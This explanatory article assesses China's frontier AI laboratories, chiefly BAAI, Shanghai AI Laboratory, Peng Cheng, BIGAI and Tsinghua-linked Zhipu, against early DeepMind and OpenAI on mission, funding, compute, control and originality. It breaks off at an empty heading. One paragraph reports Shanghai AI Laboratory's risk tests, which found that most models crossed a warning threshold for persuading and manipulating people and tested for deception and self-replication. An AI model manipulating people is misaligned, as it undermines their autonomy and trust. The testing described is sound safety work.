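# China's frontier AI laboratories and whether they can produce an OpenAI or a DeepMind

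## What counts as an OpenAI- or DeepMind-style organisation

In China, technology companies, start-ups, government-funded institutes and universities all do frontier artificial intelligence (AI) research, meaning research on the most capable AI models at a given date. People have long disputed whether the country can produce, and keep, an independent organisation devoted to general AI research, as DeepMind was when it was founded in London in 2010 and OpenAI was in San Francisco in 2015. Independent here means that the organisation sets its own research agenda and is not run as a department of a larger company, a ministry or a university. DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

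DeepMind and OpenAI have both changed form since they were founded, so it is more useful to compare Chinese laboratories with the early versions of the two. What each later gave up helps show what to look for in China.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy who had become a video-game developer and then a neuroscientist, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hodson recounts in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis hesitated before saying the letters "AGI" aloud at a San Francisco conference that August. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled pitching venture capitalists a business plan of "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else", which confused most of them. DeepMind had a couple of million dollars in total, and its founders took no salary.

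DeepMind's early work was on Atari games, starting with Pong. The researchers gave their program only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, without the ball's coordinates. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. Researchers had previously used this method mostly on toy problems. The program lost 21–0 for what felt to Hassabis like six months, though he says it may have been two, while the company's funds shrank. It then won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. The same line of work led to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hassabis's team then turned to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024.

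By then DeepMind had long belonged to Google, which bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Hassabis sold mainly because Google credibly promised enough compute (the chips and machine time used to train and run models), according to *Book review*, an essay on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him. The investor Peter Thiel was no longer backing the company, and Elon Musk seemed unlikely to raise enough money without him. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which also draws on Mallaby, recounts that Google's Larry Page gave Hassabis a choice between spending the prime of his career building up resources like Google's and using Google's to start at once. Selling may not have been the only option, since, as the reviewer points out, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic later raised such sums as independent companies, though with difficulty.

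When it bought DeepMind, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Three years later, the Oxford Martin School noted, DeepMind still refused to name the members or confirm that they had ever officially met. DeepMind's managers then negotiated for more independence, proposing, among other things, a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021, Singh reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), drawing on the Wall Street Journal. In April 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI group, Google Brain, as The Verge reported in *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. In its accounts for 2024, DeepMind described its business as specialist research and development services for other companies in the group.

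The latest change came on 5 August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced that Hassabis was giving up the day-to-day running of the laboratory. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) confirmed that he became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and that he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. ChinaTalk was therefore wrong to write that he had "resigned from Google". His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has a lesser position. He is a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and does not have the title of chief executive, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Three anonymous DeepMind engineers told Nolan, for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the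 unraveling* (2026), that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Three anonymous engineers are limited evidence, but the new reporting line supports their account.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, with Musk among its founders and early donors. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money but capped their profit at 100 times what they put in. Microsoft became the main outside backer and supplied the cloud computing.

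Five years later, the cap on investors' returns had become an obstacle to raising money. As 2025 approached, OpenAI explained in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors on this scale wanted ordinary shares. It said it would have to become "more than a lab and a startup".

The restructuring that followed took effect on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the result. The non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with a legal duty to advance its stated mission and weigh interests besides those of shareholders. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the shares (then worth about $130 billion), Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation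 keeps control because special rights allow it alone to appoint the Group's directors and to replace them at any time.

People disagree about how much that control is worth. The Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise, except for one at the outset and a second due within a year. The consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit "little more than a rubber stamp", as quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many. OpenAI was worth $852 billion and still losing money when it filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026, as O'Brien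 reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

### Five tests

These histories suggest five tests for any laboratory compared with the early DeepMind or OpenAI: mission, long-term funding, computing power, control of the agenda, and original results.

A laboratory meets the mission criterion if its people spend their time on general AI. Since ChatGPT, a laboratory has risked nothing by adopting a slogan about AGI. Better evidence would be a statement of the aim made before such statements helped to raise money, like Hassabis's 2010 talk, or a record of products or contracts that the managers turned down.

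Patient money is funding that can support a lab for years without sales, from a backer who will not withdraw it when a project disappoints. Accounts and funding terms would be evidence of this, but the backer's behaviour in a bad year would be more reliable evidence. DeepMind would have struggled to meet this criterion before 2014, when a few more months without progress on Pong might have ended the company. It gained patient funding when Google bought it that year.

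To meet the computing power criterion, a laboratory needs enough chips to train a model near the frontier and some assurance of keeping them. Chip counts and documented training runs are the direct evidence. A laboratory that depends on another company's cloud or a foreign government's export licence meets the criterion only while that company or government allows it access.

Control of the agenda is harder to observe. The questions to answer are who appoints and removes the head, who can cancel a project or demand a product, and what happened when owners and researchers disagreed. Shareholdings are an incomplete guide, because DeepMind's freedom has changed a good deal since 2014 even though Google or its parent has owned it throughout. In China, these questions apply to the state as well as to shareholders.

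An original result is a method or discovery that the laboratory produces first and rivals then adopt. DeepMind's Atari program and AlphaFold easily qualify. Matching a competitor's score does not count, especially through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

Passing one test can make another harder to pass. DeepMind obtained compute and patient funding by giving up control, and OpenAI obtained compute by taking on investors who expect a return. Neither would pass all five tests today. Google DeepMind has the computing power and the results, but it fails on control because it is part of a larger company. OpenAI keeps its mission and, on paper, its control, but its funding is weak because it spends more than it earns and has to keep going back to investors. It would be unfair to require a Chinese laboratory to pass all five tests when OpenAI and DeepMind did so only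 briefly.

Both organisations also gave AI safety as a reason for existing. Hassabis hoped to manage the dangers by gathering the best researchers into a single team, an idea sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project. OpenAI's founders saw the non-profit form as a protection against harmful AI, according to a petition from its critics quoted by TechRepublic. The five tests leave out safety because a laboratory could do original research on general AI without concern for it, so a Chinese laboratory might pass all five and still lack something the founders of both organisations thought essential.

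### How a language model is trained

Judging compute and originality takes some knowledge of how developers build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

In pretraining, developers have the model predict each token in trillions of tokens of text from the tokens before it. If the model gave the true next token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason without anyone labelling the text by hand, because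 they all help with prediction.

Training takes a lot of computation because the calculations are repeated for every token. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would need about 17 days. A mixture-of-experts model reduces the computation by using only a small part of its parameters for each token.

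A pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always answer a question well. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, much as DeepMind did with Pong. The model produces several answers to a problem, each answer is scored, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from people who compare answers, or from a second model that imitates those people. In mathematics and programming, a simple checker can often supply the scores. Pretraining matters here too, because if the model never gets anything right, there is nothing to reinforce. DeepMind had this problem in its first months of work on Pong.

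A model has open weights when its developer publishes the finished parameters for anyone to download and run. The developer may keep the training data and methods to itself. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of its founder's hedge fund, has released all its models since early 2025 with open weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek therefore earns nothing from companies that run the models on their own machines, and has to charge for access to the copies it runs itself.

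### The Chinese laboratories, and the question of 2023

The Chinese organisations that do this work fall into four kinds, though the borders between them are loose.

| Kind | Main source of money | Who sets the agenda | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-funded institute | City and national government | Directors who answer to public funders | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) |
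| University spin-off | Research grants, then investors | Professors, then company managers | Zhipu, from Tsinghua University |
| Company laboratory | The parent company's revenue | The parent company's executives | Alibaba's Qwen team |
| Independent start-up | The founder's wealth or venture capital | The founders, as far as investors allow | DeepSeek |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring Chinese researchers were publicly asking why it had not come from China. Jiang collected some of their answers in *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*, and they are best read as the views of early 2023. Bao Yungang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences pointed to the need for visionary leaders, first-rate teams and large funding, and thought OpenAI's switch to capped profits in 2019 had contributed greatly to its success. Liang Zheng, who studies technology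 policy at Tsinghua, blamed an unwillingness to pay for basic research. He said "No one is doing the step from 0 to 1" and that no Chinese company was investing heavily in such research.

Bao also said that one could ask the same question of Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which weakens any purely national explanation. Google had not managed it first either, and its hurried preview of a rival chatbot met a cool response. Neither man is quoted as blaming a shortage of chips, although the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China the previous October.

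*The Future of State-Sponsored AI Research in China*, published in The Diplomat in March 2023, is harsher about the companies. It argues that DeepMind and OpenAI had sponsors who did not rush them to make money, while Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba founded their laboratories to raise profits and had many of the researchers work inside business units as consultants. According to the article, Chinese technology companies had always looked to the state to sponsor big technical leaps, but this time the state decided to make the attempt itself, through BAAI in 2018 and three more institutes in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen in 2020.

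## Government laboratories in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen

China already had a large system of state laboratories when it began founding AI institutes in 2018, but it set up most of the new institutes as "new-type research institutions". This legal and policy category covers bodies that may take public money but hire and manage more freely than a university or state academy. The main AI examples are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen.

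### Why the state wanted a new kind of institute

The largest of the older bodies is the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a ministry-level agency with a budget of 66.78 billion yuan (about $10 billion) in 2017, according to China Policy's *Making commercial R&D a state priority* (2018). In *Controlling the innovation chain* (2023), the Berlin think tank MERICS describes a ranking of laboratories below the ministries, with national laboratories at the top and state key and provincial key laboratories below them.

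State key laboratories are numerous, but their staffs and budgets are small. *China's State Key Laboratory System* (Weinstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found staff numbers for 92 of the laboratories that the government manages. They averaged 66 full-time employees, and the largest had 205. In 2016 the 261 laboratories devoted to academic disciplines had a combined budget of 4.17 billion yuan, or about 16 million yuan each, according to China Policy's *State labs to curb duplication and improve links with enterprise*. Most of them belong to a university, a company or an institute of the Academy. A group of this size can do good research on algorithms, but it can't pay for thousands of chips and the engineers to run them.

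National laboratories were supposed to supply the scale. Weinstein and colleagues report that the science ministry approved more than 15 new ones in 2006, but only one of them existed by 2021. Chinese leaders had meanwhile concluded that the existing laboratories lagged behind foreign ones.

The alternative, the "new R&D institute", came from Shenzhen, a rich manufacturing city with few universities. *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes* (Conlé, 2024) traces it to 1995, when the city government agreed with Tsinghua University to found an institute for applied research. Other cities in Guangdong province copied the arrangement, and by June 2023 the province recognised 277 of these institutes. Shanghai had registered 36 by 2025, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission. Few of them resemble DeepMind. Guangdong's list includes research centres inside the appliance makers Midea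 and TCL, so the label alone is weak evidence that an institute is independent or ambitious.

National rules followed in September 2019, when China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions*. An institution may register as a private non-profit, a public institution or a company. It recruits openly and pays market salaries. Conlé notes that in Guangdong, even those registered as public institutions work outside the state staffing system, which governs permanent posts at public bodies. Researchers may receive shares, options or part of the income from their inventions. The ministry's rules also call for evaluation based on the quality of the work and the opinions of its users, whereas the older system relied heavily on patent counts.

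These institutes have less secure funding than a state academy. Under the rules, their income is expected to come from founders, contracts, government purchases and competitive projects. Conlé found that Guangdong does not guarantee its institutes state money, but the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission promises long-term funding to institutions that carry out strategic tasks. This is closer to how Google funded DeepMind, although it depends on what the city considers strategic.

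The ministry's rules give an institution's director a good deal of freedom from administrative procedure and much less from funders. The institution should choose its own research topics, form and dissolve teams, and allocate equipment as it sees fit. But its funders sit on the board that selects the director, and whoever established the institution may dissolve it. It must also have a Communist Party organisation to ensure that the Party's leadership is "fully and properly implemented".

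### The Beijing Academy of AI and Wu Dao

BAAI opened in November 2018 with backing from the science ministry and Beijing's city government. Peking University, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and Meituan took part. Besides its own staff, it paid professors who kept their university posts. This let it assemble a large group quickly, but it also meant that many of the leading researchers could leave and still have a university job.

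OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and that autumn BAAI started a project called Wu Dao ("enlightenment") under Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua. About a hundred researchers worked on the project, and they presented a first set of models in March 2021 and Wu Dao 2.0 that June. Wu Dao 2.0 handled both text and images and had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. It was the largest model anyone had announced at the time.

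The comparison was misleading because the two models used their parameters differently. GPT-3 is dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, some layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router. For each token *x* the router gives every expert a score, keeps only the few experts with the highest scores (the set *S*), and scales those scores so that they add up to one. The layer's output is then

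*y* = Σ *pᵢEᵢ*(*x*), summed over the experts *i* in *S*,

where *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the result from expert *i* and *pᵢ* is its scaled score. The other experts do nothing for that token. If a model of 1.75 trillion parameters used a thirtieth of them at a time, it would do about as much work per token as a dense model of 58 billion, a third of the size of GPT-3. The total measures how much a model can store. It says little about how much computation went into training, and nothing about how well the model learned.

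The unused experts still take up memory, because the next token may need them. At two bytes per parameter, Wu Dao 2.0's parameters alone would fill 3.5 terabytes, or 44 of the largest AI chips then on sale. Few organisations in 2021 could have run it, and those that could had little reason to, since nobody had yet trained such models to follow instructions in the way that later made ChatGPT popular. BAAI reported record scores on several tests, but the researchers soon moved to smaller models. In 2022 Tang's group built its next large language model with a dense design of 130 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a single server with eight chips.

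Wu Dao's components outlasted the full model. One was FastMoE, free software for training mixture-of-experts models on ordinary graphics chips, at a time when Google's tools for this were tied to its own hardware. Another was GLM, the design behind the products of Zhipu, a company Tang had helped to start in 2019, before Wu Dao began. The project also trained people who went on to run companies. Liu Zhiyuan, who led work on Chinese language models, co-founded ModelBest in 2022, and Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

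BAAI kept its reputation for a while after the departures. In April 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Nikkei that three organisations were at the very front of the field: OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, and BAAI. But BAAI's general language models of that year, called Aquila, attracted far fewer users than Alibaba's or, later, DeepSeek's.

BAAI has since done better in narrower fields. Its BGE models, first released in 2023, turn passages of text into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings, and developers around the world use them in search tools. Its Emu3 model of 2024 converts images and video into tokens and learns to predict the next one, as a language model does with words. Most image generators instead start from random noise and remove it step by step. Emu3 showed that one simple training method could work for text, images and video together.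 This is the institute's best claim to an original result, though others had tried parts of the idea before. BAAI released a larger version, Emu3.5, in October 2025.

BAAI also develops FlagOS, free software that lets the same AI program run on chips from different manufacturers. BAAI has a practical interest in this because the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in March 2025, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology.

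### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in July 2020. Its partners included Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime, died in December 2023. Zhou Bowen, who had been a chief scientist at IBM's Watson Group and then head of AI research at the online retailer JD.com, took over in July 2024.

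The laboratory's finances are hard to establish. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *Shanghai Municipal Departmental Budget for 2026* covers 27 units, including a brain research centre, but not Shanghai AI Laboratory. The commission's total budget is 7.58 billion yuan, roughly $1 billion. Some of the 1.66 billion yuan for high-technology research may reach the laboratory as project money, and the laboratory may also receive other funds from the city or central government. The budget therefore sets no upper limit on the laboratory's income, but it shows that the commission could not pay for a company-sized computing programme out of its ordinary spending.

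In June 2023 the laboratory announced InternLM, a language model with 104 billion parameters, trained with SenseTime and several universities on 1.6 trillion tokens. Training took about 10²⁴ operations, assuming six per parameter per token, which is about three times as many as GPT-3 took. Few Chinese organisations had trained a model that large from scratch at the time. The laboratory began releasing smaller InternLM models with open weights in July 2023, and added an eight-billion-parameter model to the series in January 2025.

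The laboratory released its next big model, Intern-S1, in July 2025 for scientific research. It took the language part from Alibaba's Qwen3, added a component for images, and trained the combination on a further 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them from scientific sources, according to the model card. The scientific data help the model read chemical structures, protein sequences and seismic signals. The technical report, *Intern-S1* (2025), ranks it near the top of open models for general reasoning and level with the best closed models for scientific reasoning. The report also describes a method that cut the cost of reinforcement learning to a tenth of public baselines.

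Intern-S1-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, followed on 4 February 2026. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) says that it has 512 experts and uses eight of them for each token, so about 22 billion parameters are active. The Qwen3 model on which the laboratory had built Intern-S1 also uses eight experts per token and has about 22 billion active parameters, but it has only 128 experts in total. The laboratory had in effect quadrupled the number of experts without increasing the computation per token.

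*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the laboratory's technical report, explains how the laboratory balanced work across chips. Engineers place different experts on different chips, and an ordinary router may send many tokens to experts on the same chip. The other chips then sit idle, and the busy one may run out of memory and stop the training. The laboratory divided the experts into eight groups, one for each chip, and made the router pick the best expert within each group instead of the best eight overall. Every chip then gets exactly the same amount of work, but the router can't choose two experts from one group even if both would be useful.

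The new experts began as copies of the old ones. In a trial on a model of 30 billion parameters, the engineers first gave each group copies of the experts that the old router had ranked highest. After 2,000 training steps, this version slightly outperformed the original. When they instead spread the experts ranked first to eighth across the groups, performance fell by more than 20 points. They concluded that the top-ranked experts were the best trained and that every group needed some. The finished model was four times the size of Intern-S1, but training was only about 20% less efficient.

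This is skilled engineering, and the resulting model beats closed commercial models on some specialised scientific tasks. But Alibaba had already done most of the pretraining. Training Qwen3, which has 22 billion active parameters, on 36 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The laboratory trained Intern-S1-Pro on another 6 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ operations, a sixth as many. It can therefore produce a trillion-parameter model without having the computing power to train one from scratch.

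The best evidence on who sets the research agenda is Zhou's account of how researchers choose their work, though he is the person in charge. He gave it to Fan and Jiang at the World AI Conference in July 2026 (*Shanghai AI Laboratory Director Zhou Bowen*, 2026). In each field, younger researchers select an academic committee that sets directions, allocates resources and assesses results, and it is supposed to ignore academic titles. A separate centre gives computing power and staff to people with unorthodox ideas, without requiring a long application. Proving that an idea does not work counts as a success. One doctoral student whose proposal was accepted ended up leading a bigger team than some senior researchers did.

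This resembles the early DeepMind more than it resembles a state key laboratory. But the exploratory projects are in addition to the laboratory's main tasks, and the journalists introduced the laboratory as part of the country's "national-level strategic" scientific forces. Zhou also launched a platform at the event that helps scientists from the first hypothesis to the physical experiment. Under him, AI for science has become the laboratory's central mission, which suits a public institute and avoids direct competition with the companies' general chatbots.

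### Safety research and CnAISDA

The laboratory does more work on AI risk than most Chinese developers. MERICS's *Profile*, written shortly after an international network of AI safety institutes first met in November 2024, lists tests the laboratory had published for whether language models respect human values, resist manipulation and refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction. Zhou, who like DeepMind's founders believes in AGI and worries about it, argued in July 2024 that developers should move investment from capabilities towards safety.

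In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, with two thresholds for each risk. A model past the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and developers should not release or continue developing a model past the "red line" until they reduce the risk. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. A public institute can publish such results about other developers' models more easily than a company that competes with them.

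At the same conference in 2026, Zhou compared development to climbing a mountain, where each step has to be on safe ground, and rejected the idea that progress and safety conflict. He pointed out that this is also the official position and praised the government for consistently pursuing both. His enthusiasm for safety has so far not brought him into conflict with his funders, so it is hard to know what would happen if it did.

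China was absent from the meeting in November 2024, and foreign observers wondered whether it would name one institute as its counterpart or build a network. It chose a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. CnAISDA links existing bodies including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under the industry ministry. In its first months it mainly represented China abroad and advised officials, while members such as Shanghai AI Laboratory did the technical testing under their own names. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, is part of a government department and employs its own researchers to test models.

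### Peng Cheng Laboratory and the pooling of computing power

Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018. Its main asset is a computer called Peng Cheng Cloud Brain II, which has been in service since 2020. It has 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910 processors and can perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second at the low precision common in AI. At 40% of that speed, a respectable rate in practice, it would need almost six months to train the model used as an example earlier, which has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. Though large for 2020, the computer is too small for frontier work today. The laboratory later planned a successor with about sixteen times the capacity.

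The machine's best-known product is PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters that Huawei, Peng Cheng and Peking University presented in April 2021. The researchers trained it on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips with the company's own programming framework, MindSpore, so the project did not depend on Nvidia's chips or American AI software. The model was too large for a single chip, which had 32 gigabytes of memory. The parameters alone took up 400 gigabytes, and training needs several times as much for intermediate results. The engineers therefore split the calculation in several ways at once. Some chips held different layers and passed results from one to the next, others shared the arithmetic within a layer, and copies of the whole setup worked on different batches of text.

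PanGu-α proved that this was possible, but it was not a strong model. The largest version was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, against 300 billion for GPT-3, so its training used around 15% as much computation. Its error was still falling when training ended, and its developers described it as under-trained. Peng Cheng also worked with Baidu on ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a 260-billion-parameter model that led on 60 language tasks (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, *China's Advanced AI Research*, 2022). Peng Cheng's own later model, PengCheng Mind, again relies on MindSpore.

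Since the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, the laboratory has mattered more for coordinating other organisations' computers. With Huawei it leads the China Computing Net, which MERICS describes in *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. The network is meant to connect AI computing centres, data centres and supercomputers so that users can submit jobs without knowing where they will run. Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, predicted that "computing power will be like today's electricity". Software assigns each job to suitable machines, including ones with different makes of chip, to use capacity that would otherwise be idle.

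Computing power is harder to pool across a country than electricity. A small job can run almost anywhere, but the chips that train one large model must exchange results constantly, and connections between distant cities are far slower than those inside a building. A national network can therefore give many universities and small companies access to a few hundred chips each, but it can't easily turn thirty modest centres into one large one. By March 2023 more than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning AI computing centres, and MERICS warned that rivalry between government bodies could leave the investment fragmented. The head of the National Data Administration similarly urged local governments to avoid "blind and disorderly" construction.

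### Another theory of general AI

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) takes a different approach from the other institutes. Zhu Song-Chun founded it in 2020 after returning from a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles. He compares large language models to parrots, which learn from vast numbers of examples to repeat what they have heard. He would rather imitate the crow, which can work out from a few observations how to use passing cars to crack nuts. In his view, an intelligent machine needs an understanding of physical causes, a model of what other people think, and values of its own that lead it to set its own tasks.

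In January 2024 the institute demonstrated Tong Tong, a simulated girl who lives in a virtual home. She tidies up or wipes away spilled milk without being told to, because the program assigns value to things like cleanliness and curiosity. BIGAI judges progress by comparing her with children of different ages. The approach addresses real weaknesses of the early language models, but those models have since become much better at reasoning and long tasks, and BIGAI has produced nothing as useful. Because the state funds several institutes, it can afford to let one pursue an approach the others don't share, which few investors would do.

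BIGAI's name also shows that a laboratory's name can be an unreliable guide to its mission. Hannas and colleagues point out that the usual Chinese term puts "general" in front of "artificial intelligence", and that Chinese writers often use it for any broadly capable system. An institute for "general AI" may therefore not share the founding aim of OpenAI and DeepMind, although Zhu does.

### Whether the institutes have fallen behind

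As of 2026, the strongest Chinese general models come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. As late as the end of 2024, MERICS called state-backed laboratories such as Shanghai's "frontrunners in advanced AI development", and contrasted China with the United States, where large companies lead. That reasonably described 2021, when BAAI and Peng Cheng had some of the largest models in the country. The clearest sign of the change is that Shanghai AI Laboratory, which used to train InternLM from scratch, now builds on Alibaba's Qwen3. Its July 2025 model SafeWork-R1, trained to reason about safety as well as ability, also started from a Qwen model.

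Money and chips are part of the explanation, since Alibaba can finance training from its sales while the institutes depend on grants. Incentives probably matter too, because the researchers who made Wu Dao could own part of a company if they left. Companies also learn about their models' faults from users every day. A public institute might still reach the frontier with a much larger budget, but the government has not visibly tried that since companies took the lead.

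The institutes have kept or gained importance in other kinds of work. Much of the software behind Intern-S1-Pro is free to use, including LMDeploy, which runs models efficiently, and MinerU, which extracts text, tables and figures from PDF files. Shanghai AI Laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a widely used set of tests for comparing language models. In July 2023 the government put it in charge of drafting national standards for large models, with Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and three other companies, according to MERICS. In March 2026 it launched a shared computing platform and a database of scientific material ready for AI training, as reported in *Shanghai launches super-intelligent integration computing power platform and scientific intelligence database* (2026).

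Companies benefit from such tools but have little reason to pay for all of them, so this is a sensible use of public money. It also differs from the task for which BAAI began Wu Dao. Compared with the early DeepMind, the institutes have a credible mission and longer-term funding than most start-ups, but they lack frontier computing power, and their funders can redirect them.

The government laboratories' largest contribution may be training researchers. Shanghai AI Laboratory recruits worldwide for work on large models, robotics, trustworthy AI and science, and brings in students from partner universities through joint projects. In September 2024 the education ministry and Shanghai's government founded the Shanghai Innovation Institute, which is outside the ordinary university system and admits only doctoral students. Each student has two supervisors, which is meant to tie research more closely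 to industry. Within a year more than 3,300 people had applied and the institute had chosen over 800, according to Jiemian's *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence*.

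## Tsinghua, Zhipu and the training of researchers

Tsinghua University in Beijing is the main training ground for China's AI laboratories. *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) traced the careers of researchers at twelve laboratories and found more links to Tsinghua than to the next three universities combined. A team from Tsinghua's computer science department founded Zhipu in 2019. On 8 January 2026 it became the first major Chinese generative AI start-up to go public, according to China Daily (2026). Zhipu began with university research and staff but needed investors' money to build frontier models.

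### How universities pay for AI research

The state pays for most of this work. Professors compete for project grants from the National Natural Science Foundation and the science ministry, and an ordinary foundation grant is about 500,000 yuan ($70,000) over four years. Talent programmes offer larger awards to individuals. The foundation's scheme for distinguished young scholars has paid recipients 4 million yuan each over five years, and other programmes help universities recruit from abroad.

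Companies also provide research contracts and joint laboratories. In *Can China's universities power it to victory in the global AI race?*, Packer and Huang (2025) reported that Alibaba and Tencent had increased their funding for university projects and that Huawei was working with several leading universities on AI chips. The companies have political as well as commercial reasons for this. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Packer and Huang that if the government asks a company to help keep universities healthy, "you better do that".

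Some of this money supports long-term research. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney said that Chinese universities carry out most government-funded basic research projects, which have a horizon of 10 to 15 years. But the grants are small. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 4.2 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that costs more than $8 million, or over a hundred ordinary foundation grants, before salaries and failed attempts. A university can't easily pool its grants to pay for this, because each one goes to a named professor for a particular project. Universities elsewhere have the same problem. Packer and Huang quote the 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, which concluded that training costs had "effectively excluded universities" from building leading models.

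Many professors get round this by also working for a company. Since 2015, Chinese law has by default entitled inventors at public institutions to at least half of the net income when their employer sells or licenses their invention. Rules issued in 2017 let staff take a second job at a company, or take up to three years' leave to start one without losing their post. Tang Jie used such arrangements to keep his Tsinghua post while leading Wu Dao at BAAI and helping to found Zhipu, where he is chief scientist.

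A student in such a group can work on large models without leaving the university. But a professor with shares in a company has a reason to steer publicly funded research towards its products.

### What paper counts show

China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 and the United States 7.3%, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, which summarises the 2026 AI Index. Chinese papers received 20.6% of all citations and American papers 12.6%. The average American paper was therefore cited about one and a half times as often as the average Chinese one.

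The difference is smaller among the most influential papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. The United States still produced more models that the index classes as notable, 50 to China's 30 in 2025. The index's web page, *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35, which is almost the same ratio.

These figures are weak evidence of who leads at the frontier. Companies made over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and a paper count omits whatever they keep secret. It also counts a minor improvement in medical imaging the same as the method for training a frontier model. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest systems. Chinese developers have published more about theirs, which probably brings them citations whether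 or not their models are better.

Paper counts are better evidence about the supply of researchers. They suggest that China has a great many who can reproduce and extend current work, and a new laboratory can hire them.

### Zhipu and the GLM models

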